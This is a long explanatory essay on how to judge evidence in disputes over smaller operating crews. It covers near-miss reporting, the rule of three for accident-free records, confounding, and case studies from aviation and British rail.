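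The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich's original data have not survived, so nobody can check how he got the numbers. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, analysed about 1.7 million accident reports and proposed that for every serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

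The Coast Guard's records list 395 serious ship accidents and 6,225 minor ones, or about 16 minor accidents for each serious one. Among the accidents that also appear in IHS, the ratio is 1.3 to one. The ships, waters and years are the same, so the recorded ratio depends heavily on who keeps the record. It also depends on the kind of accident. The Coast Guard's data include about three minor collisions for each serious one, but 67 minor hull or machinery failures for each serious one. A shipping company that halved its minor machinery failures would have far fewer minor accidents in total, but its risk of a serious collision might not change at all.

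An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found that low rates of recorded accidents in Finnish construction went with high rates of fatal ones. Under-reporting is one possible explanation.

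There is evidence for a weaker version of Heinrich's idea. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with a larger number of less severe injuries were also more likely to have a death. So lesser events can be a warning sign of a serious accident at the same workplace, especially if they share a cause with it. For example, a train passing a red signal and stopping in time can indicate a risk of collision. But this relationship gives no conversion rate between near misses and deaths, so a railway cannot infer from 300 fewer near misses that it has prevented one death.

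### Why people find near misses reassuring

Even when a near miss gets into the record, people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. On several Space Shuttle flights, for example, hot gas damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Because those flights returned safely, NASA managers came to regard some damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed, destroying *Challenger* and killing the seven people aboard.

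They also misread the record. On the eve of the launch, they and the engineers discussed whether cold weather made the damage worse, but they compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. The seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The morning of the launch was far colder than any of these.

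In 2003 NASA lost *Columbia* and its crew of seven after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. The safe returns were weak evidence that foam loss was usually survivable. If foam loss destroyed one shuttle in 50, 63 missions with foam loss would still all return safely about 28% of the time.

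Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested this way of thinking in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students and NASA employees and contractors read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who, short of time, had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version the mission went well. In another the flaw caused a problem, but a chance alignment with the sun saved the spacecraft. In the third the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

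In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Some learned that the rover had already driven through storms unharmed. They were more willing to drive than participants without this information and felt driving was less risky. The task stated the chance of damage, so the earlier luck should have made no difference.

In real operations the chance of damage is unknown, so surviving a near miss gives some information about it, and a person who feels a little safer afterwards is not always wrong. The experiments also used imaginary missions in which nobody could get hurt. But *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, reports the same pattern in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The pattern reversed when people saw the near miss as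 a disaster that almost happened, instead of one that didn't. If fifty near misses in a row in a staffing case end with the crew correcting the problem, the reader may feel that the operation copes well, even if some of those corrections came from the person the proposal would remove.

### Checks that an assessor can run

The most useful check is to audit a sample against a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose an assessor picks 500 train trips at random, goes through the event-recorder data, and finds 25 lapses that staff should have reported. Five of them are in the near-miss record. The best estimate of r is 20%, but with so few lapses the 95% range runs from about 7% to 41%. If the whole record contains 40 such lapses, the true number is probably between 100 and 590. An assessor comparing crew sizes has to audit each separately, because r may differ between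 them. The next section uses r to calculate the upper bound on the accident rate.

Such an audit covers only events the recorder can detect. For other events, the assessor can compare two written sources, such as maintenance logs and staff reports, and use the overlap as in the ship studies. The assessor can also survey staff confidentially, but the questions need careful design. NASA once surveyed thousands of pilots to measure how often safety events occurred. Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that reviewers concluded nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. A committee of the National Academies found that the survey had combined very different kinds of flying, defined some events vaguely, and asked pilots for information they could hardly know without analysing the flight afterwards.

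The assessor can also count the existing entries by who filed them. If conductors wrote 70% of a railway's near-miss reports, the assessor should expect a large drop in reports once the conductors leave, whether or not safety changes. This count is fairly easy with ASRS records, which list each reporter's job and who detected the problem. The assessor should also ask whether the definition of a reportable event, the form or the software changed during the period, and mark the dates of any changes on any graph of the trend.

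Finally, the assessor should find out what happens to people who report. The FAA set up its reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to take over the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that it did so because NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. This makes people report more, but it skews the reports towards violations that somebody else might have noticed. Shipping companies, by contrast, have had to pay fines for failing to report to the Coast Guard, and Dugan and Utne suggest that this may be why its database is so much larger than the others.

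At a railway or airline, the assessor can ask staff in private whether managers have disciplined anyone after a report, and check whether managers' bonuses depend on low incident counts. During a dispute over crew size, staff whose jobs are at risk also have a reason to report even trivial events, and a lone operator in a trial that management wants to succeed has a reason not to report incidents.

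## Calculating what a record without accidents shows

In a 2013 broadcast on Canada's CBC, a defender of a gas pipeline called the safety of a series of its joints "absolute" because the site had no reported failures. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but never zero. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, use this exchange to ask how small such a risk can be.

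For a record without accidents, the upper bound is the highest true risk that would still have a reasonable chance of leaving the record empty. It is more useful than dividing events by exposure, which would seem to support the defender but gives zero whether ten joints or ten thousand have gone without a failure.

### The rule of three

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors. It starts using ordinary beds for low-risk patients admitted to rule out a heart attack. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest or come to any other harm. Calculating the upper bound on the risk per patient takes four steps.

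1. If each patient has a probability p of coming to harm, each has a probability 1 − p of escaping it.
2. If one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, the probability that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 patients, this is 37% if p is 1%, but only 0.6% if p is 5%. A risk of 1% therefore fits the record easily and a risk of 5% hardly fits at all.
3. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
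4. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

For the hospital, the bound is 3/100, or 3%, compared with 2.95% from the exact formula. Quigley and colleagues credit this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for new keyhole operations. The rule works for more than about 30 trials. Below that, the exact formula is better.

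The bound is not an estimate of the likely risk. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which is 0.4% for the hospital, while Breitung and Maes prefer 1/(n + 2), or about 1%. The two differ because zero events give little information about where the risk lies below the bound, so the estimate depends on the assumptions used.

Quigley and colleagues think the rule of three is too pessimistic for comparing two ways of working. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis deaths nationally were avoidable, and a hospital that changed its procedures then had no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, which doesn't show whether the change helped. Their own formula gives 0.8%, which they take to suggest an improvement. But if the risk were still 1%, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. An estimate below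 the old rate is very weak evidence of improvement here, and someone who used this formula to approve smaller crews would approve many that were no safer.

The bound can also mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire in later decisions. For example, a railroad might have an old alerter that failed in 200 of 10,000 tests and a new one that passed all of its 100 tests. The upper bound is about 2.2% for the old alerter and 3% for the new one, so a railroad that simply chose the lower bound would keep the old one. Yet if the new alerter also failed 2% of the time, it would have had only a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests, so it is probably better. The bound shows how high the failure rate could be, which a regulator needs to know when the operator has the burden of proof, but it doesn't show which of two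 options is probably better. The article also recommends using all the available information about the risk, including what was known before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference, described in a later section, is a cautious way to do this.

### Hours, miles and missed events

The derivation is almost the same for hours or miles. If accidents happen at a steady rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λT ≈ 3, so the upper bound is 3/T per hour. The bound rises to 4.7/T after one accident and 6.3/T after two.

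The airlines in the first section's example had 50,000 hours with one pilot alone, ten minutes at a time. If those hours were free of near misses, the upper bound on the near-miss rate would be 3/50,000, or 60 per million hours. The rate for cruise as a whole was 2.5 per million hours, so the solo hours would be compatible with flying alone being 24 times as dangerous.

That calculation assumes the record contains every near miss. If it contains only a share r of them, the chance that a trial produces a recorded event is rp instead of p. The same steps give rp ≈ 3/n, so the bound on the true risk is p ≈ 3/(rn). If r = 0.3, the bound is 10/n, over three times the uncorrected figure.

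In the hospital example, staff would notice a cardiac arrest in any bed, so r is close to 1 and the 3% bound holds. But without a monitor, they could easily miss a dangerous heart rhythm that stopped by itself. If staff would notice only 30% of these episodes and the record contained none, the bound would be 10% of patients. The new policy reduces the use of monitors, which would have recorded these episodes.

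The uncertainty in r carries over into the bound. In the railway audit described earlier, the best estimate of r was 20%, with a range from 7% to 41%. If 10,000 trips produced no recorded near miss, the bound would be 15 near misses per 10,000 trips at the best estimate, but it would be 43 if r were 7% and 7 if r were 41%.

Ecologists have studied this problem at wind farms, where they search for dead birds and bats under the turbines. Searchers miss some carcasses, and scavengers remove others before the search. Huso, Dalthorp and Dai (2015), in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*, calculated how many deaths a search that finds nothing can rule out. When searchers had less than about a 15% chance of finding a carcass, the result depended clearly on what the analysts had assumed beforehand and on how precisely they knew that chance. Above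 about 45%, neither mattered much. The thresholds may differ for trains or aircraft, but an assessor whose audit gives an r of 10% should expect both sides to calculate quite different bounds from the same empty record.

### Why equal safety is hard to prove

Suppose a regulator asks only for evidence that the accident rate has not doubled with the smaller crew. If the old rate is λ₀ per hour, the bound from a clean record, 3/T, must be no higher than 2λ₀, so λ₀T must be at least 1.5. The trial therefore has to run long enough that 1.5 accidents would be expected at the old rate. If that rate is one serious accident per two million hours, the trial must last three million hours.

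The operator also has to get through those hours without an accident. If the smaller crew is exactly as safe as the larger one, the chance of this is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so the operator will fail the trial about 78% of the time. Even if the smaller crew halves the accident rate, the chance of passing rises only to 47%.

Extending the trial while still requiring zero accidents makes this worse, because an accident has more time to happen. The regulator can instead run a longer trial and allow some accidents. In each row of the table, an operation that is twice as dangerous as before has a 5% chance of passing.

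| Accidents expected during the trial at the old rate | Accidents allowed | Chance that an equally safe operation passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 22% |
| 2.4 | 1 | 31% |
| 5.3 | 5 | 57% |
| 9.7 | 12 | 82% |

An equally safe operation therefore has a good chance of passing only if the trial is long enough for about ten accidents. This is feasible for minor accidents but may be unacceptable for fatal ones, since the public would have to accept about ten fatal accidents, or about 20 if the critics are right.

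How long a trial takes depends heavily on the size of the operator. For trains, at the national rate of 1.34 human-factor accidents per million train miles, the shortest trial in the table requires 1.1 million train miles and the longest requires 7.2 million. A large railroad can run that many miles fairly quickly, but a small one that runs 50,000 train miles a year would need 22 years for the shortest trial.

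The American crew rule accepts a far shorter record, two years, from small railroads. A railroad of this size would have about an 87% chance of going two years without a human-factor accident at the national rate, and about a 76% chance at twice that rate.

### Choosing the period or the operator afterwards

The calculations so far assume that someone chose the period and the operator before looking at the results. In a dispute, people often look at the results first. An operator may start its count on the day after its last accident, or a trade association may pick the member with the best record.

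Suppose 20 operators each have an accident once every five years on average. Each averages 0.6 accidents in three years, so its chance of having none is e^(−0.6), or 55%. About 11 of the 20 will have a clean three-year record, though all 20 are equally safe. If three of the 11 happen to run smaller crews, their association can present them as operators with small crews and perfect records.

Choosing the period makes it even easier to find a record without accidents. Over ten years, one of these operators has about a 98% chance of having at least one three-year stretch without an accident. An operator with three times as many accidents still has about a 72% chance. Three clean years chosen this way are therefore poor evidence that an operator is one of the safer ones.

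Even under the rule of three, such a record is only weak evidence of safety. With T = 3 years, the upper bound is one accident a year, five times the true rate. If the operator chose the dates afterwards, even this bound is too low, because its 95% confidence holds only when the dates are chosen without regard to when accidents happened.

An assessor can deal with both kinds of selection by asking for the records of every operator with the smaller crew, covering the whole time it has used that crew. Over three years, all 20 operators together have 60 operator-years and should have about 12 accidents. Before a new trial, the parties can write down its start date, end date and participants.

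### Events too rare to measure

Regulators want some failures to be rarer than any trial could demonstrate. For civil airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting this at 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of a single aircraft flying day and night.

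The requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so each system has to be this good. But those figures also imply that the whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours in its life, so collecting the evidence would take the lifetimes of 30 such fleets.

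Littlewood and Strigini consider a system about which we know only that it has run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing such ignorance, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for at least another t hours. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, we would therefore need to have seen a billion already. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and then claims that it will probably run for a million must already have had other reasons to believe this.

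Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Testing faster than real time can shorten the wait for a system that rarely has to respond. If the system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

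All of them were writing about software, but the same arithmetic applies to people. A second pilot may be there mainly for emergencies that almost never happen. If flying solo in cruise caused one extra crash per 100 million hours, ruling out that effect would take about 300 million hours without a crash. With 150 minutes of solo flying per flight, that is 120 million flights. The research organisation RAND used the same reasoning to estimate how far automated cars must drive, which a later section examines.

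Some engineers think this pessimism can go too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini themselves deny having set one numerical limit for all systems. They note that cheaper computers now allow very extensive simulated testing, so the doubt shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. When the evidence still falls short, they think society can accept a less strict requirement, at least at first, provided it does so openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

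### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three applies only when the event rate is stable, the trials are independent and the recorded conditions represent the future operation. Real operations usually break at least one of these assumptions.

If the rate varied, 3/T still bounds the average over the recorded period, but it is a weaker guide to today's rate. Suppose a railway has run for a million hours without an accident, the last 100,000 of them with new signalling software. The bound is 3 per million hours for the whole period, but 30 per million for the hours with the new software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, the systems engineer Les Chambers argues that changing one line of code invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. This is too strict as a general rule, because a small change often barely affects the risk. However,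 Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, so it is hard to know which changes leave the risk about the same.

Independence fails when many trials share a cause of failure. If 20 engineers each drive alone for 500 trips without an accident, the record has 10,000 clean trips, which gives a bound of 3 accidents per 10,000 trips. But if the main danger is that an engineer has an undiagnosed illness, the railway has in effect tested only 20 people. Even if 500 trips were enough to expose every sick engineer, the exact formula with n = 20 would give an upper bound of 14% on the share of engineers with such an illness. That figure is more relevant when the railway is deciding whether to extend solo driving to 2,000 other engineers.

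Conditions are often easier in a trial than afterwards. An airline may start with volunteers, its most experienced captains, and routes with plenty of airports nearby. A summer trial leaves out ice and snow. The bound then applies only to those captains, routes and months, and extending it to others needs a separate argument.

The calculation is useful even though its assumptions are normally wrong. As Strigini explains in a message that Chambers quotes, it shows what the record could prove in the best case, where nothing has changed and every hour is relevant. If a claim fails even in that case, there is no need to argue about the assumptions, so the calculation can quickly rule out the weakest claims in a staffing dispute. When a record passes, the assessor still has to check whether the assumptions hold.

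### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

When a record does contain accidents, proponents may say that the difference between the crews was not statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A small study often misses this threshold even when the real difference is large.

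In a well-known example from road safety, the Virginia Highway & Transportation Research Council concluded in 1976 that the state should generally let drivers turn right at a red light. At 20 Virginia intersections, crashes with injuries had risen from 43 before such turns became legal to 60 afterwards. If traffic was about the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten, so the increase was not statistically significant. But the best estimate is a 40% increase, and the 95% range runs from 6% fewer crashes to about twice as many. These figures give no reason to assume that the change was harmless.

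Hauer (1983) called the routine use of significance tests in transport safety "a self-inflicted learning disability". He argued that knowledge builds up from small, noisy experiments, and that researchers lose much of it if they label each one "no effect". For instance, accidents might rise from 20 to 26 on each of five railroads after crews are cut. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the combined rise from 100 to 130 just about is. He recommended reporting the size of the effect and using methods that let evidence accumulate.

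Showing that two crews are equally safe requires reversing the test and showing that the data rule out anything worse than the agreed margin. Harshman (2004) argues in *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways* that it is only fair to hold a claim of no difference to the same 5% standard as a claim of a difference. With a margin of 10%, the Virginia intersections would fail this test, because the data are consistent with an increase of about 100%.

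### When a clean record is strong evidence

A clean record is strong evidence against a feared risk when that risk would almost certainly have produced an accident. Suppose critics predict one accident per 10,000 solo trips, and a railway has run 60,000 representative solo trips with no accidents. The predicted rate would produce six accidents on average over that many trips, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−6), or about one in 400. The critics should then give up that prediction, though they could still reasonably fear one accident per 50,000 trips.

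A record can even show that a smaller crew is safer. If the exposure was long enough for five accidents at the old rate and none happened, the upper bound on the new rate is 60% of the old one. An equally safe operation would go that long without an accident less than 1% of the time, so either something has improved or the record is missing accidents. Fatal accidents and derailments are hard to hide, so for them improvement is often the more plausible explanation.

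Operators can sometimes get strong evidence much faster by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Lone engineers collapse so rarely that a railway would learn almost nothing from waiting ten years for it to happen. The railway can instead have engineers stop touching the controls without warning, in a simulator or on a closed track, and see whether the alerter stops the train. After 3,000 successful tests in realistic conditions, the upper bound on the alerter's failure probability is 0.1%. These tests are good evidence about what happens when an engineer collapses, but they don't cover an engineer who is awake and misreads a signal.

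## Comparing accident rates of smaller and larger crews

Some operators already run both smaller and larger crews, so an assessor can compare the accident rates of the two. A fair comparison needs enough exposure in both groups, because the difference in rates is very uncertain if either group has had only a few accidents. The two groups also have to do the same kind of work and report events equally well. The railway in an earlier example did not meet the reporting condition. After it removed its conductors, its recorded near misses fell by more than half while the true number rose.

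The hardest condition to meet is usually that the smaller and larger crews do similar work, because operators choose where to use smaller crews. A careful railroad will start with quiet, simple lines. Its smaller crews may then have fewer accidents per mile even if they are worse at preventing them.

### How totals can hide a doubled risk

Suppose a country's one-person trains have twice the accident rate of its two-person trains, both on easy lines and on hard lines. The one-person trains run mostly on easy lines, and the two-person trains mostly on hard ones.

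| | One-person trains | Two-person trains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy lines: million miles | 90 | 10 |
| Easy lines: accidents (rate per million miles) | 18 (0.2) | 1 (0.1) |
| Hard lines: million miles | 10 | 90 |
| Hard lines: accidents (rate per million miles) | 20 (2) | 90 (1) |
| All lines: accidents (rate per million miles) | 38 (0.38) | 91 (0.91) |

Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that one-person trains have less than half the accident rate. This is an example of confounding, in which some other factor affects the accident rate and also differs between the groups. Here that factor is the difficulty of the line. (Statisticians call a complete reversal like this one Simpson's paradox.)

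The assessor can correct for it by calculating how many accidents the one-person trains would have had on their own lines at the two-person rates, which is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 19. They actually had 38, twice as many.

The correction only works if both crews have run enough miles on the same kind of line. If one-person trains had never run on hard lines, no calculation could have shown how they would do there. The two-person trains had only one accident on easy lines, so their true rate there could be anything from almost zero to 0.56 per million miles, and the easy lines alone show very little. The hard lines are more informative. The one-person rate there is between 1.2 and 3.2 times the two-person rate, with 95% confidence.

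Confounding can also make a smaller crew look worse than it is. American private charter operators had five times the accident rate of airlines in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Is Flying Private Less Safe?*. But a charter co-pilot can generally start with 250 hours of flying experience, while airline pilots generally need 1,500. Airlines also have dispatchers on the ground who help crews avoid bad weather. An analyst who compared lone charter pilots with airline crews would be measuring these differences along with crew size.

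### The 1981 task force on airliner crews

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet, for a crew of two. ALPA, the pilots' union, wanted a flight engineer as well. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981, after a deal with the union averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. The task force published its findings that July in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981).

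ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that two pilots could become overloaded, that automatic systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that crews needed a third person to help spot other aircraft. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots replied that automation had removed the need for an engineer, and that a bored third person could distract the other two. Most supporters of the larger crew claimed only that a third person added a margin of safety, not that two-person jets were unsafe. Pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

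Airlines had flown two-person jets since the mid-1960s, so both sides could cite accident statistics, but they disagreed about which accidents and aircraft to include. An FAA study excluded accidents that the crew could not have influenced, and found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person jets than for jets with larger crews. The task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently, which excluded another 50 accidents, and found a slightly higher rate for two-person jets, though the difference was not significant.

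ALPA objected that a Boeing study had put wide-body jets, which had more accidents, in the group with three-person crews. This was a reasonable complaint about confounding, but ALPA's own comparison put propeller aircraft in the group with two-person crews, and propeller aircraft had a significantly higher rate of crew-related accidents than two-person jets.

The task force then built its own database of 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them, which are labeled "crew-related" in the table.

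| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

According to the task force, only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s. Two-person crews had slightly fewer crew-related accidents per departure, while three-person crews had fewer per hour. The results differ because the three-person jets flew longer routes. The rates imply that their flights averaged about 1.8 hours, compared with 0.9 hours for two-person jets. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

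The rates also imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the data are compatible with a two-person rate per departure anywhere from about half the three-person rate to about 40% above it. They would not pass a test that allowed the two-person rate to be at most 10% higher.

The Boeing 737 allowed a closer comparison because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three, but the numbers were too small to use. In five years of FAA enforcement records, two-person 737 crews had five crew-related violations and three-person crews had three. The task force also reread the investigators' files on the 74 accidents and found that none of the investigations had addressed crew size.

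Other evidence was mixed:

- **Violations.** Crews of two and three broke flying rules at rates that did not differ significantly.
- **Altitude deviations.** Two-person crews probably had a significantly higher rate of reports to NASA's confidential system. The task force gave this little weight because reporting was voluntary and it often had to guess the crew size.
- **Near collisions.** Three-person jets had more reported near collisions per departure (25 per million, compared with 15) but about the same number per hour.
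- **Collisions.** After leaving out collisions that the crew could not have avoided, and one with an extra captain in the cockpit, the task force counted three for two-person crews and five for three-person crews. The rates per departure were almost equal.

Supporters of the flight engineer could also cite reports of near collisions in which a three-person crew had seen the other aircraft in time. The third person saw it first in 37% of these cases, slightly more than the 33% we would expect if all three were equally likely to see it first. This is good evidence that engineers looked out of the window, but it doesn't show how often the two pilots would have missed the aircraft or seen it too late without them.

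The task force concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. It called the two accident records "statistically indistinguishable" and inferred that two-person jets were "at least as safe". That inference is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. But the task force also based its conclusion on observing crews in flight and on the certification tests, which it judged had shown that two people could manage the workload. For the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development, it said only that two people could "potentially" fly them safely, and left the decision to certification.

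The record still deserved more weight here than in the dispute over American train crews. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, in the same airspace as three-person jets and under the same accident-reporting rules. If the smaller crew had caused one extra fatal accident per million departures, there would have been about 19 more fatal accidents. An increase that large would have been hard to miss, because the overall fatal accident rate stayed below one per million departures throughout the 1970s. The DC-9-80 was also a new version of a jet that airlines already flew with two people, so it was fairly safe to assume that it resembled the jets in the record.

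Two-person cockpits later became standard, and flying continued to get safer. American airlines had no fatal accidents in 2024. This record makes it very unlikely that removing the flight engineer did great harm, but it cannot show that the effect was zero, because three-person crews largely disappeared, leaving no comparison group.

ALPA once opposed two-pilot crews but now defends them. Its *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* argues that one person cannot safely fly an airliner even with the latest technology. Opponents can fairly ask why ALPA should be right this time, but its 1981 warning was milder, because ALPA conceded then that the third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

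### British trains without guards

On many British passenger trains, a guard closes the doors and signals to the driver that the train can leave. On driver-only trains, the driver closes the doors and checks that the train can leave, usually using mirrors or cameras. In 2016 Govia Thameslink Railway, which ran the Southern network south of London, was extending driver-only operation and turning its guards into on-board supervisors. The guards' union RMT and the drivers' union ASLEF opposed the change, and strikes disrupted the service for months.

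The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which the rail industry owns, said that 15 years of its research had identified no increased risk from dispatching a train without a guard. A train operator published that statement on Mynewsdesk as *Independent rail safety body concludes no increased risk from driver only operation*. According to Rail Technology Magazine's *'No evidence' DOO services increase passenger harm, says RSSB* (2016), the board also said that in over 15 years nobody had died after being caught in train doors, and that a driver working without a guard cannot misunderstand a guard's signal.

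The safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR, 2016), agreed on the main point, saying that driver-only trains had run for more than 30 years and were safe with suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. In January 2017 its chief inspector found that Southern's plans met legal requirements, and recommended some improvements, which Southern accepted.

The absence of deaths suggests that the risk is small, but it is poor evidence about whether guards reduce it. The board's figure also covered trains with guards, and two groups with no deaths cannot show which is safer. Brighton and Hove News' *Rail safety boss says driver only operation is safe* (2017) quotes the operator as saying that drivers were in sole control of a third of British trains. If that share held for all 15 years, and the expected number of deaths was 0.6 on driver-only trains and 0.3 on the others,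 the risk per train would be four times as high without a guard. There would still be a 41% chance of no deaths on any train. Injuries during boarding and departure are more common, so comparing them with and without guards on similarly crowded routes would reveal more.

RMT's main objection, quoted in SHP's *Southern rail*, was that the driver and the guard both protect the train. The unions called the regulator's report a "whitewash" (Brighton and Hove Independent, *Safety report on Southern driver only trains a 'whitewash'*). According to Railway Technology, other critics said that drivers had too little time to check the doors and that disabled passengers would lose help. The operator replied that a guard on the platform has to look in two directions at once while working the door controls. It also said a second member of staff would stay on its trains and have more time for passengers.

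This reply answers concerns about the doors better than concerns about disabled passengers. ORR's *Driver controlled operation* explains that a driver-controlled train may leave without its second member of staff if that person is unavailable and the route is suitable. A passenger who needs help to board may then be unable to travel, and a count of dispatch accidents would not include this.

The safety bodies' claims were narrower than some of the publicity. The operator said the unions now had "no credible argument". But when MPs on the Transport Committee asked George Bearfield of the RSSB whether anyone could call driver-only trains safe without qualification, he said they were safe because railways ran them within safety management arrangements. The regulator's published principles likewise require a careful risk assessment for new kinds of train and for wider use. The findings also provide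 little evidence about the safety of a lone engineer on an American freight train, because a British driver normally sits alone in the cab whether or not the train has a guard.

### Commercial flights that already have one pilot

European rules allow a single pilot on some commercial flights in small aeroplanes. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) reviewed this kind of flying for EASA in *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* and asked whether one pilot could fly a large airliner from take-off to landing. This would go much further than the solo cruise proposal, in which the second pilot is asleep on board.

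They found that single-pilot flying is feasible in some contexts, but not that it is as safe as flying with two pilots. Their clearest evidence comes from American accident data for 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar flights had 32 recorded cases in which a pilot became incapacitated. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot landed the aircraft safely.

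This comparison is useful because it starts from the emergency, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many hours each group flew. Reporting could still exaggerate the contrast, because a lone pilot who blacks out and recovers may never tell anyone, while an airline pilot has a witness. The review also cites a survey in which crew members noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include simple tiredness, but on a single-pilot flight no colleague would be there to notice.

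Rutten and colleagues give two reasons why experience with single-pilot flights in small aeroplanes does not carry over to large airliners. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aeroplanes, for example by allowing their systems to fail more often, and an airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people. Allowing one pilot in today's airliners on the same terms would therefore not provide an equivalent level of safety. Small aeroplanes are comparable to the easy lines in the train example, and no large airliners fly commercially with one pilot.

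The review considers replacing the second pilot with automation, a trained member of the cabin staff or an operator on the ground. An automatic system would have to detect the remaining pilot's incapacitation, almost instantly when near the ground, and then fly, navigate and land the aircraft, so the airliner would need to be almost autonomous. A ground operator would need a secure and reliable link. The review concludes that these problems, along with boredom and the loss of cross-checking, need solutions before one pilot could be as safe as two.

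### Why the FAA ended the Citation exemption

In September 2026 the FAA stopped letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets certified for two. The practice began in 1984 with an exemption for Cessna. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), some commenters had worried about safety. The agency replied that no data specifically showed one-pilot flights in the smaller Citations to be less safe than two-pilot flights in the larger ones. It also expected the exemption to provide data for a possible general rule.

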